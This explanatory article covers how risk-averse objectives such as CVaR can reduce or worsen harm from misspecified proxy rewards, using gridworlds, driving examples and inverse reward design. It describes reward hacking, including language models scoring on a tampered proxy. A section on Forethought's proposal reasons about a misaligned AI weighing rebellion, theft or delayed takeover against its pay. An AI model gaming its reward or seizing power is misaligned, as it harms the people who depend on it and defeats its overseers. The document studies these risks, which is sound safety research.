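# When risk aversion over a proxy reward reduces harm from a misspecified reward

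## Proxy rewards, risk measures and what is uncertain

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by giving it numerical rewards for its actions. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, until the episode ends. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. An episode's return is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor. Most environments involve chance, so the same policy earns different returns in different episodes. Standard methods look for the policy with the highest average, or expected, return. This makes them risk-neutral, meaning they rank a certain return of 10 equal to an even chance of 0 or 20.

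Specifying the right reward is hard. For a self-driving car, it would have to cover arrival time, comfort, traffic law and much else, and *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) notes that many of these are difficult to measure and to weigh against each other. Designers therefore train the agent on a proxy reward, which only approximates the true reward. The true reward reflects everything the designers want and penalises every harm they care about appropriately. An agent that maximises the proxy may cause harm that the proxy doesn't penalise correctly. One remedy is to make the agent risk-averse, so that it gives extra weight to its worst outcomes or discounts uncertain rewards. Whether this reduces the harm depends on what the agent is averse to.

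### How a proxy goes wrong

The tomato-watering gridworld is a small test environment laid out on a grid of squares. The agent should water tomato plants, but it can also tamper with its own observations, for instance with a bucket, so that every plant appears watered. The proxy reward counts plants that appear watered, and the true reward counts plants that are. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put several language models into this environment without training them on it. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the proxy and 3.41 on the true reward, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.01 on both. By the proxy GPT-5-mini is far ahead, and by the number of plants watered it is behind. (The prompts did not state the goal, so the scores are evidence of a gap between two rewards and not of any intention to cheat.)

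Reward misspecification is any difference between the proxy and true reward that changes which behaviour scores best. A proxy that doubles every true reward is harmless. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define misspecification in nearly the same way, as the proxy's failure to preserve the true reward's ranking of outputs.

Reward hacking, in which an agent exploits such a proxy, has been hard to define. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. Hardly any proxy meets this condition, because expected return is the sum of the rewards for each state-action pair, weighted by how often the policy visits that pair. (The list of these frequencies is the policy's occupancy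 measure.) If two rewards rank policies differently, some change in the frequencies will usually raise one expected return and lower the other. The paper proves that when the agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, the only exceptions are cases where one of the two rewards is constant.

A definition under which almost everything is hackable does not help much in telling good proxies from bad ones. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare the agent with a reference policy, the ordinary behaviour that designers had in mind when they wrote the proxy. (Their own term is "base policy".) A reasonable proxy correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$, optimised for the proxy, earns less true return than the reference policy:

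$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R),$$

where $J$ is expected return and $R$ the true reward. The correlation requirement excludes silly cases, such as a "proxy" that is the true reward with its sign reversed. The threshold means that merely mediocre behaviour does not count as hacking.

A positive correlation between proxy and true reward does not reliably prevent reward hacking. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found reward hacking in simulators where the two were clearly positively correlated. They also sort misspecified rewards into three kinds and give a traffic-control example of each.

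- **Wrong weights.** The proxy contains the right considerations in the wrong proportions. Suppose the city cares about commuting time and also about hard acceleration, which raises carbon emissions. A proxy with too small a weight on acceleration underprices the emissions.
- **Wrong concept.** The proxy measures a different quantity that is supposed to express the same idea. Average vehicle speed stands in for average commuting time, for example, although a few cars held at a standstill hardly dent the first and can ruin the second.
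- **Too narrow a scope.** The proxy measures the right thing in too few places or for too short a time. A city that monitors speed on its highways only may push the congestion onto local streets.

These kinds of misspecification differ in how harm affects the proxy return, which a risk-averse agent uses to judge outcomes. If the weights are wrong, a harmful event still lowers the proxy return, though by too little, and a bad enough event can be among the agent's worst outcomes. If the concept is wrong or the scope is too narrow, the harm may not change the proxy return, or may even raise it.

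### Measuring risk

A risk measure turns a whole distribution of returns into a single number by which to rank policies. The one that dominates this literature is conditional value at risk, or CVaR: the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. For a random return $Z$, Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, write it as

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_u(Z)\,du,$$

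where $\text{VaR}_u(Z)$, the value at risk, is the smallest number $z$ such that the return is at most $z$ with probability at least $u$.

Take ten equally likely returns: −20, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12. Their mean is 7. At $\alpha$ = 10% the worst fraction is the single return −20, so CVaR is −20. At 20% it is the average of −20 and 8, which is −6. At 25% the cut falls in the middle of an outcome, and CVaR takes two and a half returns: (−20 + 8 + 4.5) / 2.5 = −3. At 100% it is the mean again. A smaller $\alpha$ makes a more cautious agent. (Some authors count from the other end and write 95% where others write 5%.)

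A common shortcut defines CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the value at risk. For continuous distributions the two agree, but on a list they can differ. Here the value at risk at 25% is 9, four returns lie at or below it, and their average is 1.5 instead of −3. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, avoid the error with a formula that holds for any distribution. With $\alpha$ again the size of the tail, it reads

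$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_\sigma\left(\sigma - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \sigma - Z)\big]\right).$$

In the example, the maximum is at $\sigma$ = 9. The average shortfall below 9 is (29 + 1) / 10 = 3, so the maximum value is 9 − 3/0.25 = −3.

CVaR is also the lowest average return that an adversary could produce by changing the probabilities of the outcomes, if no probability may be multiplied by more than $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha$ = 20% the limit is a factor of five, so the adversary puts probability one half on −20 and one half on 8, giving an average of −6. The adversary cannot change the returns, and an outcome with probability zero stays at zero. This matters for misspecified rewards because CVaR can give more weight to a loss that is already in the distribution of returns, but cannot add one that is missing.

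Worst-case risk and entropic risk also recur. Worst-case risk ranks a policy by its lowest possible return, which is the limit of CVaR as $\alpha$ goes to zero. Entropic risk is $-1/\lambda$ times the logarithm of the mean of $e^{-\lambda Z}$. It approaches the mean return as $\lambda$ goes to zero and the worst case as $\lambda$ goes to infinity (*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, 2025).

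The choice of measure can change which policy is chosen. In the Guarded Maze from *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022), an agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The shortest path runs through a zone where a guard stands in 20% of episodes and takes a random toll. The toll follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 32 points, so it is sometimes very large. Averaged over all episodes, the toll is only 6.4 points, and the short path has the best expected return. But in the worst 5% of crossings the toll averages about 76 points, far more than the agent can lose by taking a detour, so the long path has the better CVaR.

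### Chance, doubt about the environment, doubt about the reward

In the maze, outcomes varied because of chance in each episode. But CVaR is a formula for random quantities in general, and researchers have applied it to quite different ones.

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) describes an automated taxi service that tries to keep journeys short. Traffic lights and pedestrian crossings delay the taxi at random, no matter how much experience the system has. This is outcome uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty. The system also starts each day without knowing which roads are busy. This is knowledge uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, and the system can reduce it by driving around.

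A single CVaR can cover both kinds of uncertainty. The agent of Rigter and colleagues has a probability distribution over how its environment might work, and it maximises the CVaR of the total return, which depends on both the true state of the roads and the lights. The adversary can then split the factor $1/\alpha$ between the two. At $\alpha$ = 5% the factor is twenty, so the adversary might make a congested city four times as likely and a bad run of lights within that city five times as likely. The reward function stays fixed and known throughout, so there may be uncertainty about how long a journey will take, but not about how bad a long journey is.

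Doubt about the reward is also knowledge uncertainty, but it concerns what the designers want rather than how the world works. Javed and colleagues start from a distribution over reward functions, which may come from human demonstrations, people's stated preferences between behaviours, or a hand-written proxy that the agent treats as evidence of its designer's intention. They compute the policy's expected return under each candidate reward function, then maximise a weighted mix of the average over all candidates and the CVaR, which here is the average over the worst fraction of candidates. Because they take the expectation first, differences between individual episodes have already been averaged out when they apply the risk measure. A policy that crashes once in a hundred trips therefore gets no extra penalty for varying from trip to trip, only for disagreement among the candidates about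 how well it does on average.

Risk aversion is essential here because, as Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design*, an agent that maximises expected return over a distribution of reward functions behaves exactly as if it had one reward function, their mean. An agent can also combine the two kinds of knowledge uncertainty. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to a distribution over environments and rewards together.

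An agent can also be certain of its reward and wrong. Take the city that monitors speed on its highways only, with made-up numbers, and give its traffic controller two policies:

- Keep cars on the highway: proxy return 8 every day, true return 8 every day.
- Divert cars onto local streets: proxy return 10 every day, true return −40 every day.

If the controller treats the proxy as the true reward, its distribution over reward functions has all its weight on one function, so CVaR over reward functions equals the expected proxy return for every $\alpha$. CVaR over outcomes also equals the expected proxy return, because neither option's proxy return varies from day to day. Diverting therefore scores 10 and the other option 8 under both measures, at every level of risk aversion.

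This changes if the controller gives 2% probability to a reward function that also counts the local streets and agrees with the true returns above. Diverting then has an expected return of 9, so a risk-neutral controller still diverts. But the CVaR of diverting over reward functions, at the 5% level, is (2 × −40 + 3 × 10) / 5 = −10, so a controller that maximises this CVaR keeps the cars on the highway.

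Without that doubt, risk aversion can respond only to the spread of the proxy return, and the better policy may have the wider spread. Suppose keeping cars on the highway earns 12 on nine days out of ten and 2 on the tenth, when a breakdown blocks a lane. Suppose also that the true return is the same. The average is 11, and a risk-neutral controller correctly chooses the highway. Under CVaR at 10%, the highway policy scores 2 and diverting scores 10, so risk aversion causes harm by leading the controller to flood the local streets with cars.

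A CVaR objective in effect subtracts a penalty from each policy's expected return. This penalty, the CVaR deviation, is the gap between the policy's mean return and its CVaR. Other forms of risk aversion subtract different penalties. For any use of risk aversion to work, the penalty on harmful policies must be large enough to cancel what they gain on the proxy, and the penalty on harmless policies must be small.

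Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, writes down an explicit condition for methods that mark down doubtful rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[|\Delta(s,a)|\big] \le f\big(\sigma_m(s,a),\ \sigma_h(s,a)\big).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the proxy's error for action $a$ in state $s$, $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement within an ensemble (a set of models trained for the same job), and $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among the people who rate the behaviour. The function $f$ increases with both kinds of disagreement. If the condition holds and $f$ is small when both are small, large errors can occur only where there is disagreement, so an agent that avoids disagreement also avoids large errors. Singha assumes the condition and does not derive it. The controller that is certain of its highway proxy violates the condition, because its uncertainty is zero and the error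 is 50. The inequality also does not guarantee that errors are large wherever disagreement is high. Models and raters can disagree about harmless behaviour, and penalizing disagreement then lowers performance without preventing any harm.

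## Accidents that lower the score: a worked example and a driving benchmark

For a CVaR objective, the penalty and the harm fit into two short equations. Write $J_{\text{proxy}}$ and $J_{\text{true}}$ for a policy's expected proxy return and expected true return, and $D_\alpha$ for its CVaR deviation. Let $H$ be its expected unpriced harm, the average amount by which the proxy return overstates the true return. Then

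$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = J_{\text{proxy}} - D_\alpha, \qquad J_{\text{true}} = J_{\text{proxy}} - H.$$

Both equations hold by definition. An agent that maximises CVaR subtracts $D_\alpha$ where it ought to subtract $H$. When it compares policy A with policy B, it therefore overrates A by

$$\big[H(A) - H(B)\big] - \big[D_\alpha(A) - D_\alpha(B)\big].$$

A risk-neutral agent subtracts no penalty, so it overrates A by the first bracket alone. Tail weighting helps to the extent that, among the available policies, those with higher CVaR deviation also do more unpriced harm. (This is the reference's own derivation, from the definitions alone.) Only differences between policies matter, so a harm or penalty that is the same for every available policy cancels out.

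$D_\alpha$ depends only on the spread of the proxy return, and $H$ depends only on the gap between the proxy and the true reward. Whether $D_\alpha$ and $H$ rise and fall together therefore depends on the environment and on how the designers wrote the proxy.

### Three choices

In each of these made-up examples, an agent chooses between a harmless policy and one whose expected harm missing from the proxy reward is 5 points per trip. The level $\alpha$ is 5% unless stated otherwise.

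In this example, a self-driving car can drive fast or slowly. A fast trip scores 10 on the proxy unless it ends in a crash, which happens 5% of the time and lowers the score to 2. That score includes the delay but not the injuries, which would subtract another 100 points. A slow trip always scores 9. Fast trips average 9.6 on the proxy, so a risk-neutral agent drives fast, and its expected true return is 4.6. The crashes are the worst 5% of fast trips, so the fast policy's CVaR at the 5% level is 2, while the slow policy's is 9. An agent that maximises CVaR therefore drives slowly and avoids the crashes.

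This result holds for a wide range of $\alpha$. Once the tail is wider than 5%, it also includes ordinary trips, and the CVaR of driving fast becomes $10 - 0.4/\alpha$. That is 6 at $\alpha = 10\%$, 8 at 20%, and 9 at 40%, where the two policies tie. Above 40%, the agent drives fast again.

Now suppose that the harm saves time. In 5% of trips the car cuts across a crowded square and scores 14, and the remaining trips score 10. Each short cut does 100 points of unpriced harm. The alternative is again a steady 9. The policy with the short cuts wins on the mean, by 10.2 to 9, and on CVaR, by 10 to 9, so both kinds of agent choose it and the harm continues. The harmful trips are the best twentieth, and CVaR at 5% leaves them out. A smaller $\alpha$ makes no difference, because even the worst trip under this policy scores 10. (Traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators contain harmful behaviour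 that scores well in this way.)

In the last example, the harmless policy has the more variable score, as it did for the traffic controller whose highway sometimes lost a lane. It scores 12 on 90% of trips and 4 on the other 10%, when roadworks delay the car. The harmful policy avoids the roadworks by driving along a cycle path. It scores 10 on every trip, but each trip also does 5 points of harm that the proxy reward leaves out. A risk-neutral agent compares the mean scores, 11.2 and 10, and chooses the harmless policy. An agent that maximises CVaR compares the scores on the worst trips, 4 and 10, and chooses the harmful one.

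| Example | Policy | Expected proxy return | CVaR deviation | CVaR at 5% | Expected unpriced harm | Expected true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Fast | 9.6 | 7.6 | 2 | 5 | 4.6 |
| Crash | Slow | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Short cut | Crosses the square | 10.2 | 0.2 | 10 | 5 | 5.2 |
| Short cut | Steady | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Roadworks | Waits | 11.2 | 7.2 | 4 | 0 | 11.2 |
| Roadworks | Uses the cycle path | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

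A risk-neutral agent overrates the harmful policy by 5 points in all three examples. A CVaR agent underrates the car that might crash by 2.6 points, which is an error in the safe direction, but it still overrates the short cut by 4.8 points and the cycle path by 12.2.

Designers cannot always avoid the last result by choosing $\alpha$ well. For $\alpha$ above 10%, the CVaR of waiting at the roadworks is $12 - 0.8/\alpha$, which rises to 10 at $\alpha = 40\%$. With these numbers, every $\alpha$ that keeps the car from speeding also sends it down the cycle path.

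### How much an accident can count

The crash example works because the proxy return does fall in a crash, just not by enough. Consider a policy that normally scores $z$ and has an accident with probability $p$, which lowers the score by $c$. As long as $p$ is no greater than $\alpha$,

$$\text{mean} = z - p\,c, \qquad \text{CVaR}_\alpha = z - p\,\frac{c}{\alpha}.$$

Maximising CVaR then amounts to maximising the mean with the accident's penalty multiplied by $1/\alpha$. The crash lowers the proxy return by 8, so at $\alpha = 5\%$ it counts as a loss of 160. The true loss is 108, so the agent is somewhat too cautious. The correct level would be 8/108, or about 7.4%. In general it is $c/(c+h)$, where $c$ is the proxy's penalty for the accident and $h$ is the harm that the proxy leaves out.

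Designers who knew that ratio could correct the penalty in the proxy. This would work better than compensating through $\alpha$, which applies to the whole return. If the proxy correctly penalizes a scraped bumper by 1 point, an agent whose worst trips are the ones with scraped bumpers will treat each scrape as a loss of up to 20 points.

The factor $1/\alpha$ is also only an upper limit, and an accident's weight may rise by less. An accident that happens in 10% of trips can have its probability raised at most tenfold, to certainty, however small $\alpha$ is. Lower-scoring outcomes can also displace an accident from the tail that CVaR averages. Suppose that 5% of fast trips end in a harmless traffic jam that scores 0, while another 5% end in the crash that scores 2. The worst 5% of trips are then all jams, so CVaR at 5% is 0 whether or not the car also crashes. An agent that maximises CVaR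 therefore gains nothing by preventing crashes, whereas a risk-neutral agent would gain 0.4 points per trip.

If the accident does not lower the proxy return, $c$ is zero and multiplying it doesn't help. A very small reduction is hardly better in practice. If a crash lowered the proxy return by 0.1 and did 100 points of harm that the proxy doesn't count, the right level would be about 0.1%. The agent would then have to learn from the worst one in a thousand trips, and learning has proved difficult even with much wider tails.

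### The maze and the driving game

In 2022, Greenberg and colleagues studied this difficulty in settings where the reward already penalised the danger. In their Guarded Maze, the reward includes the full penalty the guard imposes on the short path. The experiment therefore treats the reward as correct and tests whether an agent can learn to maximise CVaR, not whether doing so reduces a harm that the reward penalises too little.

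The standard method was a policy gradient, which adjusts the policy a little after each batch of episodes. The CVaR version plays $N$ episodes, finds the return $\hat q$ that cuts off the worst fraction $\alpha$, and changes the policy in the direction

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i\,:\,R_i \le \hat q} (R_i - \hat q)\,\nabla \log \pi(\tau_i).$$

Here $R_i$ is the return of episode $i$, and $\nabla \log \pi(\tau_i)$ is the change that would make the actions in that episode more likely. Because $R_i - \hat q$ is negative or zero, the update makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely. It doesn't use the other episodes, so with the paper's batches of 400 episodes and an $\alpha$ of 5%, the agent learns from only 20 episodes per batch.

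This method failed in the maze. At the start of training, the agent moved more or less at random and reached the target by the short path in about 70% of episodes and by the long path in about 10%. It soon learned to avoid the guard, and the share of long-path episodes rose to as much as 50%. But none of those successes was among the worst 20 episodes in a batch, so the agent never learned from them. In its worst episodes, it now wandered without meeting the guard or reaching the target. These all scored −32, the maximum deduction for steps. With every $R_i$ equal to $\hat q$, the update was zero and learning stalled.

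Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success, and they prove that it is hard to escape. Suppose that the worst fraction $\beta$ of a policy's episodes all have the same return, and that $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$. Then the probability of getting past this plateau in $n$ training steps is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

For a million steps, batches of 400 episodes, $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\beta = 25\%$, the probability is below one in ten million. In the maze the plateau was far wider, at one point covering 90% of episodes. Larger batches make the problem worse because $N$ appears in the exponent, so the worst 5% of a larger batch falls on the plateau more reliably. Starting from a policy trained to maximize the mean does not help, because that policy takes the short path.

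Their remedy separates bad luck from bad decisions, since either can produce a low return. Training begins with $\alpha$ at 100% and lowers it to the target over the first 80% of the steps, so that the agent also learns from its successes early on. Meanwhile, a sampler makes the environment harsher, with more frequent guards and higher tolls, and corrects the updates for the altered odds. The agent learned the long path only when both were used. With the gradual schedule alone, it learned the short path, because early training was too close to risk-neutral. With the sampler alone, it did not learn from its successes.

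The paper's driving game resembles a real accident more closely. The agent's car follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds and should stay close without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the leader picks a random manoeuvre, with a 0.2% chance of braking hard, so about 4% of episodes contain at least one emergency stop. The agent sees the leader with a delay of 0.7 seconds, to represent reaction time. The target $\alpha$ is 1%, or four episodes in a batch of 400.

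Here the standard CVaR method did worse than a risk-neutral agent even on CVaR, the measure it was supposed to improve. The new method reduced the CVaR cost by 28% relative to the baselines. Its agent kept a greater distance from the leader, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided the rare collisions that the risk-neutral agent had. This is how a cautious driver should behave, though the simulation is small and the policy network has only one hidden layer of 32 units.

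Greenberg and colleagues explain in an appendix that they took six reward terms from an earlier driving benchmark, covering such things as distance, speed, smoothness and lane position. None of the six explicitly penalised collisions, so before applying CVaR they added a penalty of 5 points for every time step in which the two cars overlap. How the agent would have driven under the original six terms is unknown, and that experiment would have been more informative about misspecified rewards.

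In the paper's third benchmark, an agent rents servers to answer user requests, and demand surges about once every three days. A risk-neutral agent kept four servers running by default, while the standard CVaR method kept eight running at all times. The new method kept five and added more when demand surged, so its average cost was only 7% higher than the risk-neutral agent's and 33% lower than the standard CVaR method's. Some of the performance loss that appears to come from risk aversion is therefore due to poor optimisation, not the CVaR objective.

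### Later methods

To use the sampler, someone must be able to control the environment, by sending more guards or a leader that brakes more often. Later methods try to avoid this requirement.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, observe that caution often matters only in some places. On an empty highway, a cautious driver and a risk-neutral one drive much the same way. Their policy therefore mixes a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one, using weights that depend on the state. The risk-neutral part can learn from every episode, and it brings the agent to the target often enough that the worst episodes are no longer all identical failures. In a version of the maze where the guarded square gives a random reward with a standard deviation of 30, the mixture learned the long path and the standard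 method again failed. The mixture suits this maze because the long path matches the risk-neutral policy almost everywhere after the first move.

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps all episodes but replaces each return $R$ with the smaller of $R$ and a cap $C$, then maximises the mean of the result. Mead and colleagues prove that if $C$ equals the value at risk of the best CVaR policy, any policy that is optimal for the capped returns is also optimal for CVaR. An episode whose return exceeds the cap counts the same as one that just reaches it, but the agent can still learn from it. The right cap isn't known beforehand, so the method estimates it during training.

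Mead and colleagues also made the maze harder. In the original, an agent that idles loses at most 32 points, so idling has a better CVaR than the short path. They removed that limit, so an agent that never reaches the target does far worse and training can settle on the short path. All six training runs with their method found the long path. None of the six runs with the standard method reached the target. A stronger baseline, which applied a modern policy-gradient algorithm to the worst episodes, found the long path in two of six runs and the short path in one.

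They also used a driving task, in which the risk is a long delay. The agent chooses between types of road. Each stretch of highway takes 1, 2 or 18 units of time, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. A stretch of country lane takes 7 units with 70% probability and 8 with 30%. The highway is faster on average, at 6.4 units against 7.3, but its worst case is 18 units, compared with 8 for the lane. An agent that learns to take the lane has learned to avoid long delays, so its success is not evidence about whether it would avoid crashes.

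The newest of these methods, from *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026), adds a second training signal based on the quantiles of the return, which the agent can learn from all its data. In the paper's maze, with only 20 episodes per update, the standard method again failed to learn a reasonable policy. Return capping earned high returns but did not settle on the long path in every run, while the new method settled on it quickly and reliably. Four years after the first maze, researchers can train a CVaR agent much more dependably, at least in small environments.

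In all these tests, the danger is a noisy or costly region that the designers wrote into the reward. Even this can be hard to arrange. Luo and Delage left out two simulated walking robots because their agents could earn high returns while wandering near the starting point, which made it unclear what would count as risk-averse behaviour. In terms of the identity above, the benchmarks measure how well an agent can maximise $J_{\text{proxy}} - D_\alpha$, and they contain no $H$. Better optimisation would more reliably stop the speeding car, but also more reliably send the other car down the cycle path.

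### When the harmful act is the gamble

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) applies the same idea to harms on a far larger scale. It argues that developers should train AI systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. Such an AI would take $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. This would provide a second line of defence if an AI turns out to be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers would pay the AI for its work, and a risk-averse AI would prefer a modest wage to a risky attempt at seizing power.

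The proposal uses a utility function in place of CVaR. If $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars, its utility is

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-aw},$$

with $a$ = 0.01 as the main example. Ranking gambles by the expected value of this function is the same as ranking them by entropic risk with $\lambda = a$. At this setting the sure $40 has a utility of 0.33 and the gamble an expected utility of 0.32. The function never exceeds 1, so beyond a few hundred dollars more money adds almost nothing.

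Suppose that such an AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, which would win it practically everything, and expects nothing if it fails. Suppose it also sees only a 51% chance that the developers will keep their promise to pay. Rebellion has an expected utility of 0.50. An offer of $394 has an expected utility just above that, so the AI cooperates. A risk-neutral AI with the same chance of success would want more than half of the universe's resources to cooperate, even if it were certain of being paid.

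This calculation leaves out the harm that a rebellion would do to people. The AI holds back because it might fail and lose its wage. Forethought's argument therefore depends on the harmful act being the riskier option, as driving fast is for the car. When the harmful act is the safer option, risk aversion makes it more attractive. In another of Forethought's examples, an AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. It cooperates when $a$ is 0.01 but steals when $a$ is above about 0.07, because the theft is nearly certain to succeed. Developers who want to prevent rebellion should therefore not just make the AI as risk-averse as they can.

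It is also uncertain whether training could instil the right attitude. Developers can offer an AI real choices between small sums, but they cannot safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. Forethought suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000. It also cites early experiments in which language models learned risk aversion at low stakes, and this carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to enormous stakes. But the models only answered questions about the enormous gambles, so the experiments could not show what a model would do with a real opportunity.

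A more basic objection is that a sufficiently powerful AI might expect its rebellion to succeed. If it puts the chance of success at 95% and the chance of payment at 90%, no offer is large enough to make it cooperate, because utility cannot exceed 1 and the expected utility of cooperating is at most 0.90. Risk aversion then favours rebellion, because it is the safer option. An AI might also accept its wages for years and rebel once the odds had improved.

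Forethought accepts that the scheme would not restrain an AI this confident, but replies that less powerful AIs will probably come first, and that the same AI may be less confident earlier in its training. These AIs would have reason to doubt that they could rebel successfully, since an apparent opportunity might be a test and monitors might be watching. They would also have reason to expect payment, because the sums are small and developers could build a record of paying them. The AI need not think that rebellion would probably fail, only that payment is more likely than success. Developers could pay these AIs to reveal that they are misaligned and to do safety research, which might help align the more powerful systems that follow.

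## Lavaland: a robot that doubts its reward on unfamiliar ground

A car crash lowers the proxy return a little, and CVaR can magnify that drop. But to avoid a danger that doesn't affect the proxy at all, an agent needs some reason to doubt the proxy itself. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) shows where such doubt could come from. In its running example, a designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward for dirt, grass and targets and tests it on maps with no other terrain, but the robot is then put to work in a place that also has lava.

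### The proxy as evidence

Alice watched the robot in training and was satisfied. Her proxy is therefore good evidence that she likes what the robot did on those maps, and poor evidence about anything else. Inverse reward design turns this into a calculation. It describes each path $\xi$ by a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of grass cells the path crosses, and assumes that the path's reward is a weighted sum of them, $w\cdot\phi(\xi)$. If $w^*$ stands for the weights that Alice really has in mind, the probability that she writes the proxy weights $\tilde w$ for the training environment $\tilde M$ is

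$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^*\cdot\phi(\xi)\big]\Big).$$

The expectation is over the paths that a robot following $\tilde w$ would take in $\tilde M$, so Alice is likely to choose a proxy if it leads to behaviour that scores well on the true reward in training. Her skill is described by $\beta$. She picks a proxy at random when $\beta$ is zero, and almost always picks one of the best when $\beta$ is large.

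Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a candidate $w$ is the true set of weights:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature list of the robot's training behaviour, and $P(w)$ is the prior, the probability the robot assigned to $w$ before it saw the proxy. The divisor $\tilde Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy Alice could have written.

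Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each step subtracts 1 point and that the training map offers two routes, one with 4 steps that cross two grass cells and one with 6 steps on dirt. Alice's proxy sends the robot along the dirt. If each grass cell truly subtracts another 3 points, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −10. If grass subtracts nothing, the dirt route is still worth −6 but the grass route is worth −4. With $\beta$ = 1 and a choice between only these two behaviours, the probability that Alice would write a proxy favouring dirt is 98% in the first case and 12% in the second. After seeing her proxy, a robot that started out thinking the two cases equally likely would be 89% sure that grass subtracts points.

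The same calculation gives no information about lava. No training path crosses lava, so the lava count is zero in $\tilde\phi$ and in the behaviour that any other proxy would have produced. The weight on lava is therefore multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of $\tilde Z$. A candidate reward explains Alice's choice equally well whether it puts lava at −10, 0 or +10. Whatever number Alice's proxy assigns to lava, the robot's belief about lava stays at its prior, provided the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others.

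Computing $\tilde Z$ exactly would require the robot to plan a route for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One sums over a random sample of proxies. The other sums over all paths instead, as in the standard formula for inferring a reward from demonstrations. With this second shortcut, the robot in effect treats the training behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it $\beta$ times.

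### Planning for the worst candidate

Maximising the expected reward would ignore this doubt, so the paper's robot samples candidate weights and picks the path with the highest worst-case reward across them. For example, the robot might choose between a 4-step path that crosses one lava cell and a 6-step detour, with three equally likely weights on lava.

| Weight on lava | Lava path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
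| −10 | −14 | −6 |
| 0 | −4 | −6 |
| +10 | +6 | −6 |
| Average | −4 | −6 |
| Worst case | −14 | −6 |

The robot crosses the lava if it maximises the average reward over the three candidates, but takes the detour if it maximises the worst-case reward. Maximising CVaR also leads to the detour for any $\alpha$ below about 83%, so avoiding the lava doesn't require extreme caution.

If crossing lava truly loses 10 points and the proxy ignores it, the proxy misses 10 points of harm on the lava path. The penalty on that path, which is the gap between its average and its worst case, is also 10. The detour has no harm and no penalty. The penalty matches the harm here, although the proxy contains nothing about lava, because Alice's maps had no lava. That omission made her proxy wrong about lava and also left the robot unsure about it.

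### The experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The score is the share of runs in which the robot touches lava.

In the side-effect variant, the robot has a separate feature for each terrain, including lava, and only the weight on lava is uncertain. In the reward-hacking variant, the robot has two sensors that agree throughout training. At test time, one sensor reads lava as a target and the other reads it as grass. Training can determine only the combined weight of the two target signals. If a real target is worth 10, all 10 points might come from the first sensor's signal or all from the second's. A cell that only one sensor reads as a target may therefore be worth 10 or nothing, so a cautious robot prefers the target on which both sensors agree.

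The harder variants have no lava feature. The robot instead observes 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain. In one variant, Alice fits a linear reward directly to these numbers, using 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and targets. In the other, she trains a classifier to sort cells into those three types, then assigns a reward of +1 to targets, +0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass.

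In all four variants, the cautious robot touched lava less often than a robot that followed the proxy literally. With a lava feature, it reliably avoided the side effect and was fooled by the false targets much less often. The paper plots the shares without giving exact figures, on a scale that ends at 40% of runs for the variants with simple features and 80% for those without. Raw observations gave nearly the same result as a lava feature. Many sets of 50 weights assign the same rewards to dirt, grass and targets but different rewards to lava, and some penalise it.

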